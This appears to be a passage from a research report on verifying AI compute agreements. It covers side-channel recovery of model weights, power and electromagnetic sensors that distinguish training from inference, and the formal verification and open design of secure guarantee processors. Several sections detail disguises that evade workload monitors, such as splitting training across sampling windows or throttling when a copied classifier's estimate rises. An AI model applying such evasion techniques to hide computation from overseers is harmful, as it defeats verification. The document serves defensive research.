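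To identify an operation, researchers can run known operations on an identical device, record their traces, and look for the closest match. Recovering individual weights is harder. In a simple chip, the power needed to store a number rises roughly with how many 1s it has in binary. If an attacker inputs 1, 5 and 11 and the chip multiplies each by a secret weight of 3, the products are 3, 15 and 33, which have 2, 4 and 2 ones, so power should peak at the second input. With a weight of 5, the products are 5, 25 and 55, which have 2, 3 and 5 ones, so the peak should come at the third. Because measurements are noisy, attackers average over many traces and choose the weight whose predicted power use correlates best with the measurements.

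### Recovering models from small devices

In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues placed an electromagnetic probe close to small microcontrollers running neural networks and recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, the activation functions and the weights. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator, in *TPUXtract*. They compared its emissions with those of candidate layers and recovered each layer's type and settings, but not the weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues extracted weights from the small GPUs on Nvidia's Jetson boards.

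These attacks required physical access to a device much smaller than a data-centre GPU, where many parallel units blur the signal. There is some evidence that larger GPUs also leak information. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals how a network's layers are arranged.

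Some researchers who developed these attacks have also worked on verification. The 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues has ten authors, including Bhasin and Picek, who worked on *CSI NN*, and Aysu, who worked on *TPUXtract*.

### What a verifier wants to measure

A verifier wants to know whether a GPU is training a model or running a finished one (inference), and roughly how much computation the GPU has done. This is much less information than someone stealing a model needs. Longview Philanthropy invited proposals for sensors that would measure power, electromagnetic emissions or heat to count clock cycles or tell training from inference. These could be new devices or existing parts of a server, such as a network card modified to log its own activity securely. Longview wanted the sensors to capture only what a specific policy goal requires and to keep everything else private.

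Baker and colleagues would use sensors to help check whether an operator has declared all its workloads. The verifier re-runs samples of the declared workloads on physically secured chips to check that they give the declared results. The computing used by all the declared work should then match the total estimated from the sensors. A higher sensor estimate would suggest undeclared work. The verifier must therefore be able to predict how much power a given workload draws on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. They also want tests for code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial re-run.

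### Bounding compute with a power meter

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations a second. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they can perform at most

10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is about a quarter of the 10^26 cap in the earlier example, so the site would need at least 116 days to reach the cap. The calculation requires only the number of chips and their top speed, so no sensor is needed. However, top speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so an agreement would have to specify which operations count.

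If a meter showed the site drawing full power all month, the reading would be consistent with 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but it would not show whether the site had trained one large model, answered users' questions or run weather simulations. The power level gives a weak hint. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which training left only about 3 per cent of the rated power unused, compared with about 21 per cent for inference. But an operator could easily raise an inference service's power draw by adding useless calculations.

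Knowing that a chip is running at full power does not establish how many operations it performs, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100. Even with 16-bit numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some values make more transistors switch than others. An operator can run its declared work on values that use little energy, such as zeros, while the verifier has to allow for values that use more, and then use the difference for hidden work.

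Two limits apply to the hidden work, which must fit within both the spare energy and the spare time. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the most hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, also as a share of capacity, is the smaller of

[h(r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀/F] / r_hidden and (1 − h)γ.

r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden one can use. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about the power the chip uses for anything other than computing, F is its top speed, and γ is how many times faster it runs in the hidden format. With 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, the worst case is h = 0.42. The energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work.

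The table applies these limits to the example site, assuming that its capacity refers to 16-bit operations. Each row keeps the conditions above it.

| Condition | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude (share of capacity) | At the example site in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy cost | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
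| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured parts of a language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| The chip was never in a cold, unused state | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

A real operator might not reach these upper limits. To find out how much one could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same energy. The best cheating run hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity behind declared work equal to about 22 per cent. At the example site, that would mean declaring 5.6 × 10^24 operations and hiding a further 1.1 × 10^25.

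The hidden work in this test used 8-bit integers, which Kimpson and colleagues do not consider a viable format for training a frontier model from scratch. If hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, the limit in the top row falls from 1.16 to 0.66. The limit of 0.34 is more doubtful, because the verifier must know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work reduces the limit only to about 1. All the measurements come from one model of GPU and its own energy counter, so the site totals are only illustrations.

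### Telling training from inference

Training involves a more complicated cycle than inference. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), computes how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The processor spends much of the optimizer update waiting for memory, so its current usually dips.

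In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded this pattern with a coil clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify first whether a workload was AI and then whether it was training or inference. On language models absent from its training data, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time.

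Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. In 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. On GPU models left out of its training data, it was at least 99 per cent accurate for undisguised workloads, which is better evidence that the method generalises than tests on a single chip can provide. However, an operator that controls the software could forge the readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume secure boot, a protected path for the readings and signed messages, which brings back the on-chip problems that an external sensor is meant to avoid.

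Even a highly accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the 30-second windows that contained no training. At that rate, a GPU doing only permitted work would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A practical monitor would have to combine evidence from many windows before anyone sent an inspector.

### Accuracy against an evader

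A classifier's score on honest workloads is an average over programs that weren't written to fool it. But an evader can look for the program that the classifier handles worst and run it every time.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise for training workloads over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. In the last round, the evader could examine the classifier. One disguise placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two of the classifier's five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Another ran a copy of the classifier and switched to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30 per cent. Such disguises evaded the classifier up to 94 per cent of the time before it was retrained on them. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had seen, but it caught unseen disguises of this kind only 43 to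 87 per cent of the time.

Watching for longer may not make up for a low detection rate, because the same disguise may exploit the same weakness in every check. Ten checks, each with a 43 per cent chance of success, would catch the operator 99.6 per cent of the time only if they were independent.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on all 17 language models. On four of the models, they also measured how much each disguise slowed training compared with ordinary training of all the weights. The detection ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

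| Disguise | Detected after training on honest work only | Detected after also training on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimizer update into small pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the computation | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training steps with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Hiding small updates in a long stream of inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

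The hardest disguise to detect uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of parameters, so the update takes up about 1 per cent of the recording. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for the brief, deep dip in current during an update, which raised detection to between 98 and 100 per cent. They designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well it would detect untested disguises. LoRA also limits what the operator can change in a model, so it is probably more useful for adapting an existing model than for training a new frontier one.

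Even when the disguise works, the lost speed matters for an agreement because it gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time to discover the run. At a loss of 69 per cent, the 116-day run at the example site would take more than a year.

### Checking the operator's declaration

A verifier could record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, without having to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detection model learned only from permitted activity: reading a prompt, generating text, and idling. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows containing prohibited training, including training hidden by five kinds of disguise. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three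 seconds.

Kimpson also tried the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained with disguised workloads detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the GPU, but it also flagged every window of permitted prompt reading. The one trained only on undisguised workloads flagged 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the shared runs. A classifier that performs well in the study that introduced it may therefore be unusable on other people's workloads.

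The weak point of Kimpson's method is the reference recording, because the verifier makes it on the operator's hardware. The monitor sets its alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of the windows in a separate calibration recording score above it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, training made up just over 5 per cent of the total, and the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. The monitor then detected none of the best-hidden run, but raised no extra alarms on permitted work. A test with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of it.

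Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recording, spread it over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. The reference has to include each kind of permitted work, so a company that serves many models under varying demand would need far more recordings than this experiment, which used one small model of 168 million parameters. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and Kimpson did not test hidden LoRA updates.

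An alarm would show only that the GPU did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake or a scientific calculation. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of it idling. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would raise more than 11,000 alarms an hour.

### Measuring a whole data centre

A meter on a whole building's electricity supply would be easier to install and guard than a coil on every GPU. In large training runs, the chips usually compute together and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

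In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it over five minutes, hiding up to 73 per cent of observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. At the example site, a run that needs 116 days undisguised would take 223 to 425 days with the disguise.

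These results look promising for a treaty, since the meter is cheap and the only effective disguise is expensive. But the power data come from a mathematical model, and Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference part of it themselves. They acknowledge that other workloads with a similar rhythm of power use would also trigger the detector. Measurements from a real data centre with thousands of GPUs would be much stronger evidence.

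### Detecting cheating without exposing trade secrets

Gargiulo and Kulp clamp their coil around a GPU's power cables. Maia and colleagues found that the magnetic field there reveals a network's topology, so a treaty sensor in that position might expose a company's designs to a rival state. It could also threaten users' privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that reconstructed users' text from side-channel evidence of which specialised parts of a model processed it.

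The simplest protection is to measure less often. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was 96.6 per cent accurate at 9.8 million samples a second and still 94.6 per cent accurate at 38,000, because nearly all the signal lies below 20 kilohertz. Slower sampling should make it harder to recover fine details such as weights, but these experiments tested only how well a sensor detects training, not how much information it leaks. Even a slow meter would reveal something about a training run, since the run's rhythm depends on the size of the model, how much data is processed at once, and how the chips share the work.

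Low sampling rates also help an evader. The rule that detected hidden LoRA updates relies on a dip averaged over 20 milliseconds, which a meter taking two readings a second would probably miss. The verifier therefore has the most reason to demand detailed measurements when the operator is trying hardest to hide something. A reasonable compromise might be a slow meter for the whole site and faster sensors on a random sample of GPUs.

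Processing the data inside the sensor would limit what leaves the building. Kimpson's method reduces each five-second window, about a million samples, to 25 numbers. A sensor could calculate these internally and transmit only an alarm. But the verifier could not then search old recordings for a disguise it learned about later. To allow this, the parties could keep encrypted recordings on site and require a key from each side to open them, though they would need rules to stop the operator from withholding its key after an alarm.

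Both sides would have to trust the sensor, and the verifier would worry that somebody had replaced it or fed it a false signal. The two sides could inspect the design together and seal the finished device, which should run cool enough to fit inside an ordinary hardware security module.

The wiring between the sensor and the chips would also need protection. Kimpson's coil missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the main board, and an operator might install batteries behind a building's meter to smooth out the fluctuations in power draw during training. Inspectors would therefore have to check every power path to the chips and seal the connections that the sensor depends on.

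## Mathematical proofs about secure processors

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in a chip's design, including flaws nobody has thought of, which a series of failed attacks cannot do. Most of the checks described so far end with a small device that holds a secret key and signs a report, and both sides of an AI agreement would want assurance that this device does only what they agreed. University researchers have produced such proofs for several small processors.

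### Noninterference

The basic property is called noninterference. Suppose a chip runs twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. If everything an observer may see is identical in both runs, the observer learns nothing about the secrets. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, give a formal definition. For a circuit f with public inputs P and secret inputs S, it amounts to

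f(P, S) = f(P, S′) for every P, S and S′.

For a chip that runs over time, the two outputs must match at every clock cycle, so the property also covers when an output appears. Suppose a program checks a PIN digit by digit and stops at the first error. If the PIN is 1234, the program outputs "wrong" for both 1999 and 1239, but it takes longer to reject 1239, which reveals that more of its digits are right.

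The same equation can describe protection against interference. If S is input from an untrusted operator and f gives the rules stored in the chip, noninterference means nothing the operator sends can change the rules.

Engineers can check the property directly by giving two copies of the design the same public inputs. They then use a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to look for secrets that make the outputs differ. If the solver proves that there are none, the property holds. This is difficult for large designs because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of possible states.

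### Following a secret through the gates

Information-flow tracking needs only one copy of the design. It labels every wire 1 if the wire's value may depend on a secret and 0 otherwise. Each logic gate then needs a rule for labelling its output.

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A crude rule labels the output secret whenever either input is secret. This is safe but too cautious, because a public 0 on one input makes the output 0 whatever the secret is. The precise rule labels the output secret only if both inputs are secret, or if one is secret and the other is a public 1.

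| Secret input | Public input | Output | Crude label | Precise label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | Same as the secret | 1 | 1 |

Tiwari and colleagues introduced this approach, gate-level information-flow tracking (GLIFT), in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* (2009). *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021) notes that tracking in hardware can also detect secrets leaked through timing.

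Engineers usually run the labels in a simulation before the chip is manufactured. If an output has no label at the end of a run, no other value of the secret could have changed it in that run. But with a different public input, the secret might affect that output. A simulation therefore tests the runs the engineers tried very thoroughly, but it doesn't prove that the design is secure for every input.

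Even precise rules produce false alarms. If an AND gate combines a secret bit with its opposite, the output is always 0, but the rule still labels the output because both inputs have labels.

Precise tracking also takes a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues applied CellIFT, a leading tool, to Mega-BOOM, an open-source processor design with 136,000 cells (basic logic blocks). The labels made the design 5.81 times larger and its simulation 143.72 times slower, so a ten-minute simulation would take about a day. Crude rules take less computation, but *A Unified Model for Gate Level Propagation Analysis* (2020) found that on standard test circuits, they nearly always gave significantly different results from precise rules. *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* reduces the work by tracking whole registers (small groups of bits) instead of single bits.

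Fan and colleagues developed a tool that starts with crude rules and adds precision only where needed to eliminate a false alarm. Across the processors they tested, this cut the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times, without producing more false alarms than CellIFT.

SecVerilog, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2015, moves the check into the language engineers use to write the design. The designer marks data as secret or public, and an automatic checker rejects any design in which a secret might reach a public output. The result covers every input without simulation. However, *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that such checkers may reject secure designs because they cannot follow the logic that prevents a leak. Designers can declare exceptions, but an auditor must understand the design deeply to judge whether an exception is safe. Under an AI agreement,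 the auditor might work for a rival state and have never seen the design before.

### Devices that must reveal something

A flexHEG guarantee processor would violate strict noninterference whenever it signed a report, because the signature depends on its secret key. A useful theorem has to allow the agreed reports and rule out any other leak of secret information. It must also establish that the reports are correct, since a chip that outputs only zeros satisfies noninterference.

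*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) proves the correctness of a system that controls a light bulb over a network. Bugs often arise where two layers of a system meet, because the people who built them made slightly different assumptions. The researchers therefore verified the application, device drivers, compiler and processor as one system, using Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step of a proof. Their theorem covers the system's behavior at its inputs and outputs, but not leaks through timing.

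A device can meet its specification and still leak secrets. Lau and colleagues give the example of a specification that lets a processor respond to an interruption at any of several moments. A processor that responded immediately only when a secret bit was 1 would meet the specification but reveal the bit.

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) combined correctness and secrecy in one definition. It compares the real device with an imaginary one that consists of the specification and an emulator. The emulator has to reproduce every signal on the real device's wires, cycle by cycle, without knowing the secrets, and it can only send the specification queries that any user could send. If it succeeds, nobody can learn more from the wires than a user could have learned from those queries.

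The researchers used their framework, Knox, to prove this for three small devices. One stores a backup key and releases it only to someone with the right PIN, allowing ten wrong guesses. The proof failed at first because the device took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the count after a right one. An attacker who controlled the power supply could have used this difference to get around the limit. The program was correct and could survive a power cut, so ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. The fix was to make the code take the same time in both cases.

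Knox could not handle the arithmetic of public-key signatures, which a treaty device would need, but its successor, Parfait, can. In *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye (2024) used Parfait to verify a certificate-signing device that runs on Ibex, an existing open-source processor.

| | Knox: PIN-protected backup | Parfait: certificate signer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 60 lines | 40 lines |
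| Hardware design | 2,670 lines | 13,500 lines |
| Software | 190 lines | 2,300 lines |
| Proof written by people | 470 lines | About 800 lines, plus an existing verified library |
| Checking by computer | 3.6 hours | 80 hours |

Parfait's hardware checker processes about 300 clock cycles a second, while the chip runs at 100 million. The 80 hours of checking therefore cover less than a second of operation, about the time the device needs for one signature. But the checker treats keys and messages as algebraic symbols, so the check covers every possible key and message.

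Once the framework existed, Athalye wrote and verified the software for a second application in two hours, and moved the proofs to a different processor in another two. The checker must still run on each new combination of software and hardware, which took 100 hours for the signer on the second processor.

The verified signer produces 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices. Much of the gap comes from using a compiler that is itself proven correct but produces slower code. This speed would be ample for a chip that reports once a minute.

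### Proofs about timing

Parfait's theorem covers one program on one processor. Granite, the 2026 work by Lau and colleagues, separates the program from the processor with a "leakage contract", a list of everything that may affect the processor's timing. The list includes the memory addresses a program uses, the outcome of each branch, and whether a number to be multiplied is zero. Granite's theorem states that nothing else affects the timing. If a program keeps its secrets out of the listed items, it cannot leak them through timing at the level of clock cycles, even through a type of leak nobody has discovered yet.

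The verified processor starts on later instructions before earlier ones finish and guesses which way a branch will go. This kind of guessing made many commercial processors vulnerable to Spectre, a family of timing attacks made public in 2018. Lau and colleagues also wrote an automatic check for programs and used it to prove that an encryption program leaks no secrets through timing on their processor.

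Lau and colleagues could not complete their proof until they corrected a mistake in the contract. When an interruption occurs, the processor jumps to an address held in a special register, so a secret written to that register would affect what the processor does next. The first version of the contract did not list writes to this register, and an earlier proof about software had also missed them.

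Earlier researchers used automatic solvers to check processors against similar contracts, but they assumed that the processor computes correctly. Granite proves correctness and secrecy together. The processor's components have separate proofs, so a designer can replace one without redoing the whole proof. Adding the branch predictor took less than a day.

### What to prove about a guarantee processor

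A guarantee processor has to keep the operator's workload private while reporting on it. Let P be everything the observer may know, S the operator's private data, R the approved report, and O(t) the observer's view at clock cycle t. The theorem would be:

if R(P, S) = R(P, S′), then O(P, S, t) = O(P, S′, t) for every t.

If the cap is 10^26 operations and the approved report shows only whether a run stayed below it, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations and one of 8 × 10^25 must look identical to the verifier, including the clock cycle in which the report appears. The signing key needs the Knox definition instead, because a different key changes every signature.

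The parties would have to decide what each observer can see. If a rival can watch the encrypted traffic between chips, the amount and timing of that traffic will reveal something about the workload. Knox lets a specification list permitted leaks, so the parties could permit this one or require the processor to hide it.

A second theorem would concern updates. Petrie and colleagues would let a group as large as a quorum of states control the processor's rules. If F(t) is the active software at cycle t and the agreement requires k of n parties to approve a change, the theorem would be:

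if F(t + 1) ≠ F(t), then at least k of the n parties have validly signed F(t + 1).

The proof would assume that nobody can forge a signature or steal the parties' keys, and it would apply only to the software the researchers examined. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update might change the rules for accepting later updates, so one badly written update could end the guarantee. The parties could keep the signature check in permanent memory, or require every update to come with a new proof.

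Researchers could also prove that no entry in the compute log described earlier ever decreases during a session. But this proof could not establish that the entries were accurate. If the AI chip can perform operations that the processor does not observe, the log will understate the compute used even if the processor follows its rules.

Existing proofs cover some of what Petrie and Aarne want from the processor, but they leave several gaps.

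| Requirement | State of the proofs |
|---|---|
| Public-key signatures | Parfait has verified a device that produces them |
| Secure random numbers | Knox and Parfait exclude physical random number generators |
| Reliable clock | Athalye leaves real-time clocks to future work |
| Software updates | Granite assumes that the program memory never changes |
| Fast encryption circuits | Knox supports them with simple software; Parfait does not |
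| Standard server connections such as PCIe | Athalye expects these to need new techniques |

In an MIT master's thesis, Zhao (2024) has since extended the Knox definition to devices with true random number generators. Closing the other gaps would probably take years of engineering, but they don't seem to be fundamental obstacles. Nobody has yet combined all these features in one verified device.

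### A small monitor or a whole GPU

Ibex, the processor in Parfait's signer, starts at most one instruction at a time and has a two-stage pipeline. Athalye expects that proofs about processors that can run several instructions at once, or run them out of order, will need new methods. A GPU is far more complicated. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, each running many operations in parallel, as well as memory controllers and links to other chips. Its design is also secret, so outside researchers could not write a proof about it even if their methods were powerful enough.

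Manufacturers could produce such proofs themselves. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia GPUs contain 10 to 40 small control processors, and that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security logic on them. This may well make the chips safer, but a rival state could not check a proof about an unpublished design. Proofs would be most useful to an agreement if each party could read the specification and run the proof checker on its own computers.

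The guarantee processor might also become too large for these methods. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to repeat the work of one of the AI chip's 192 computing units. If the chip performs 10^15 operations a second, each unit performs about 5 × 10^12. A processor like Ibex, running at 100 million cycles a second, is at least 50,000 times too slow. The stronger flexHEG designs also send all the chip's data through the guarantee processor, and current network cards handle up to 800 gigabits a second.

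Designers could split the device in two. A small verified core would hold the keys, the log and the update rules, while larger unverified circuits did the heavy arithmetic and encryption. Athalye, Kaashoek and colleagues propose a similar division in *The K2 Architecture for Trustworthy Hardware Security Modules*, strictly separating communication, storage and work on secrets so that each part can have its own proof. But a fast encryption circuit has access to both secret data and the outgoing wires, so it could leak data even if the core is sound. That circuit would need its own proof, which should be easier to write than one for a general processor because the circuit's structure is repetitive.

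### Outside the proof

All these proofs describe a chip as a machine that moves from one digital state to the next. Knox and Parfait assume an attacker who can send any digital signal and observe every response, but cannot change the voltage or measure power draw or radiation. This assumption is realistic for a security device attached to a hacked server, but it leaves out the fault injection and power measurements that an operator holding the device could carry out.

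Designers could extend a proof to cover some faults. For example, they could prove that skipping any single instruction never makes the processor accept an unsigned update. The parties would still have to judge whether an attacker could cause a worse fault.

A proof about the design code, or register-transfer level (RTL), does not show that the factory built that design. Someone would have to inspect the silicon to establish that. There is also a smaller gap before manufacture, because Granite's design passes through a 200-line translation program that has not been proved correct. The parties would have to trust this program, the proof checker, and about 700 lines that define the instructions and the contract. Parfait relies on more tools, including two compilers and an automatic solver. These are much smaller things to trust than an entire chip design, but a subtle error in one of them could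 invalidate the result.

The most serious risk for a treaty may be a specification that permits the wrong thing. Parfait's certificate signer accepts a command that loads a new signing key, and the specification does not restrict who may send it. This does little harm to a certificate authority, because an intruder who replaces the key still cannot read the old one. Under an AI agreement, however, an operator who loaded the key before the device entered the registry would know that key and could forge every later report. The proof would remain valid, because the device would still match its specification.

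### The HACMS argument

David Dalrymple makes the best-known case for proof in the flexHEG debate. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) cites HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a project run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, to protect the software of military vehicles. He says the project showed between 2013 and 2017 that people can build software with no exploitable bugs. In most of computer security, defenders have to avoid every mistake because attackers need only one. Dalrymple argues that proof reverses this advantage for software, so that a sufficiently capable defender wins however capable the attacker is.

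A weaker claim has some independent support. Athalye cites a study of verified distributed systems as evidence that proof is effective at eliminating bugs in the components it covers. The claim of "no exploitable bugs at all" is stronger, because it holds only if the specification excludes everything an attacker might want and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Lau and colleagues describe how the second condition can fail. HACL*, a widely used library of verified encryption software, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, but on some processors the time depends on the numbers being multiplied.

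HYDRANOS, a European research project based in Darmstadt, plans to build reconfigurable security circuits into chips so that engineers can change the defences when a new attack appears. According to its description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, attacks such as Spectre have undermined decades of security research that treated hardware as flawless, and engineers can do little to repair a chip after manufacture. If a treaty device used these circuits, the parties would have another kind of update to approve, and any proof about the old configuration would have to be redone.

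Granite weakens the objection from Spectre because it extends proof to the hardware behaviour that such attacks exploit, though so far only for a simple processor. It doesn't answer the objection from physical attacks, and Dalrymple doesn't claim that proof can. He calls protection against physical and electromagnetic attack "less clearly possible" and relies on a sealed enclosure with sensors, noise generators and a mechanism that disables the chip. HACMS is therefore good evidence for using proof on the guarantee processor's software and logic, but almost no evidence about whether the whole device would withstand attacks by its owner.

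Dalrymple also expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce. His example is adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4, an operating-system core that already has a correctness proof, and verifying them. He says this would take a great deal of intellectual labour, some of which AI might take over. This kind of work suits AI well because a proof checker tests every step, so rival states could accept a proof without trusting the system that wrote it. They would still have to trust the checker and agree on the specification. Each side's experts could read a certificate signer's 40-line specification in an afternoon, but they might need much longer to work out what it fails to forbid.

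## Open chip designs and the inspection of finished silicon

Parfait's proof about a certificate signer covers the design code of its Ibex processor, which a rival state could download and check for itself. But that state would receive manufactured chips, so an agreement needs both a design that the two sides can read and a way to check that the finished chips match it.

### A design both sides can read

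If an American company sold a guarantee processor with a secret design, China would have to trust that company, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese product. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect flexHEG to be most distinctively useful in international governance. But a rival country has little reason to believe a guarantee processor's reports unless that country's own engineers can look for hidden functions in the processor, run proofs about it and attack copies of it.

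Publishing the design removes only part of the need for trust. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* lists the assumptions behind today's TEEs, including that the design is secure, that the factory followed it, and that nobody learned the chip's secret key during manufacture. Reading the design helps only with the first of these three.

### From code to package

Software tools translate the design code (RTL) into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools turn the netlist into a layout, a file of the exact shapes in every layer of the chip. According to HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, the owner of a design may hand the RTL or netlist to an outside design house, which produces the layout. The factory, or foundry, uses the layout to make masks, the stencils used to print the pattern onto silicon. Each finished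 piece of silicon, called a die, still needs packaging and testing. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that as many as ten parties may handle a chip during these last steps.

Someone could add a hardware trojan at any stage.

| Stage | Possible alteration | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | An insider or outside supplier adds a hidden function | Both sides read the code and prove properties of it |
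| Tools | A corrupted tool changes the gates | Engineers repeat the translation with different tools |
| Layout | Someone swaps cells, the standard building blocks of logic | Each side compares the layout with the netlist |
| Mask | Someone changes the file before the foundry makes the masks | Inspectors compare images of a finished chip with the layout |
| Die | The foundry alters the doping, the impurities that set a transistor's behaviour | Specialised imaging or electrical tests |
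| Package | A handler substitutes another chip or adds one | Inspectors image the chip and check its registered key |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from a state, because a factory that adds a trojan to a mask puts a backdoor in every chip of the production run. This adds no extra cost and leaves no signs of tampering on the chips, whereas an operator has to attack them one at a time.

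Chips have been substituted at the packaging stage in ordinary commerce. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes opening memory cards labelled with the same brand and capacity. The chips inside varied widely, and he suspected that some came from unauthorised production.

### Open roots of trust

A root of trust is a component that must work correctly for the rest of a system to be secure, such as the circuit that performs the first check at start-up. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust built around the Ibex processor core. It can be a separate chip, which makes it easier to inspect. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design that chipmakers build into larger processors. A verifier can read Caliptra's code, but the surrounding chip supplies its power, clock and stored secrets, and that chip's design is usually closed.

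University platforms are also open, but they solve different parts of the problem. *Research Directions* describes Keystone as an open-source software framework for TEEs that still needs hardware with a secure root of trust. Sanctum adds small hardware extensions to block software attacks that exploit timing, but neither Sanctum nor Intel's SGX protects its signing key from an attacker who measures the chip's power use.

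Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who publishes as "bunnie", has gone furthest in designing a chip for inspection. His Baochip-1x, which TSMC makes with a 22-nanometre process, has an open bootloader and mostly open logic. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* lists several features that a treaty device would need, including a random number generator, counters that only go up, protected key storage, a tamper mesh and fault-injection sensors. In *Our Campaign Has Launched!* (2026), Huang invited orders for an evaluation board, which costs $9.50. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) reported that deliveries would begin by the end of June 2026. The chip is an early product for developers and has no record of resisting attacks by a state.

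None of these designs could serve as a complete guarantee processor. The Baochip's main processor runs at 350 megahertz and handles 32 bits at a time, so it would manage only about 11 gigabits a second even if it processed new data in every cycle. Current network cards carry up to 800 gigabits a second. Memory is also a limit, because Petrie and Aarne's compute log needs about 30 bytes per AI chip, and entries for roughly 70,000 chips would fill the Baochip's 2 megabytes of working memory.

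A chip of this kind could still be the small core in the split design described earlier. OpenTitan's Ibex core has an advantage because Parfait's proofs already cover a device based on Ibex. The faster circuits around the core would need their own published design and inspection.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

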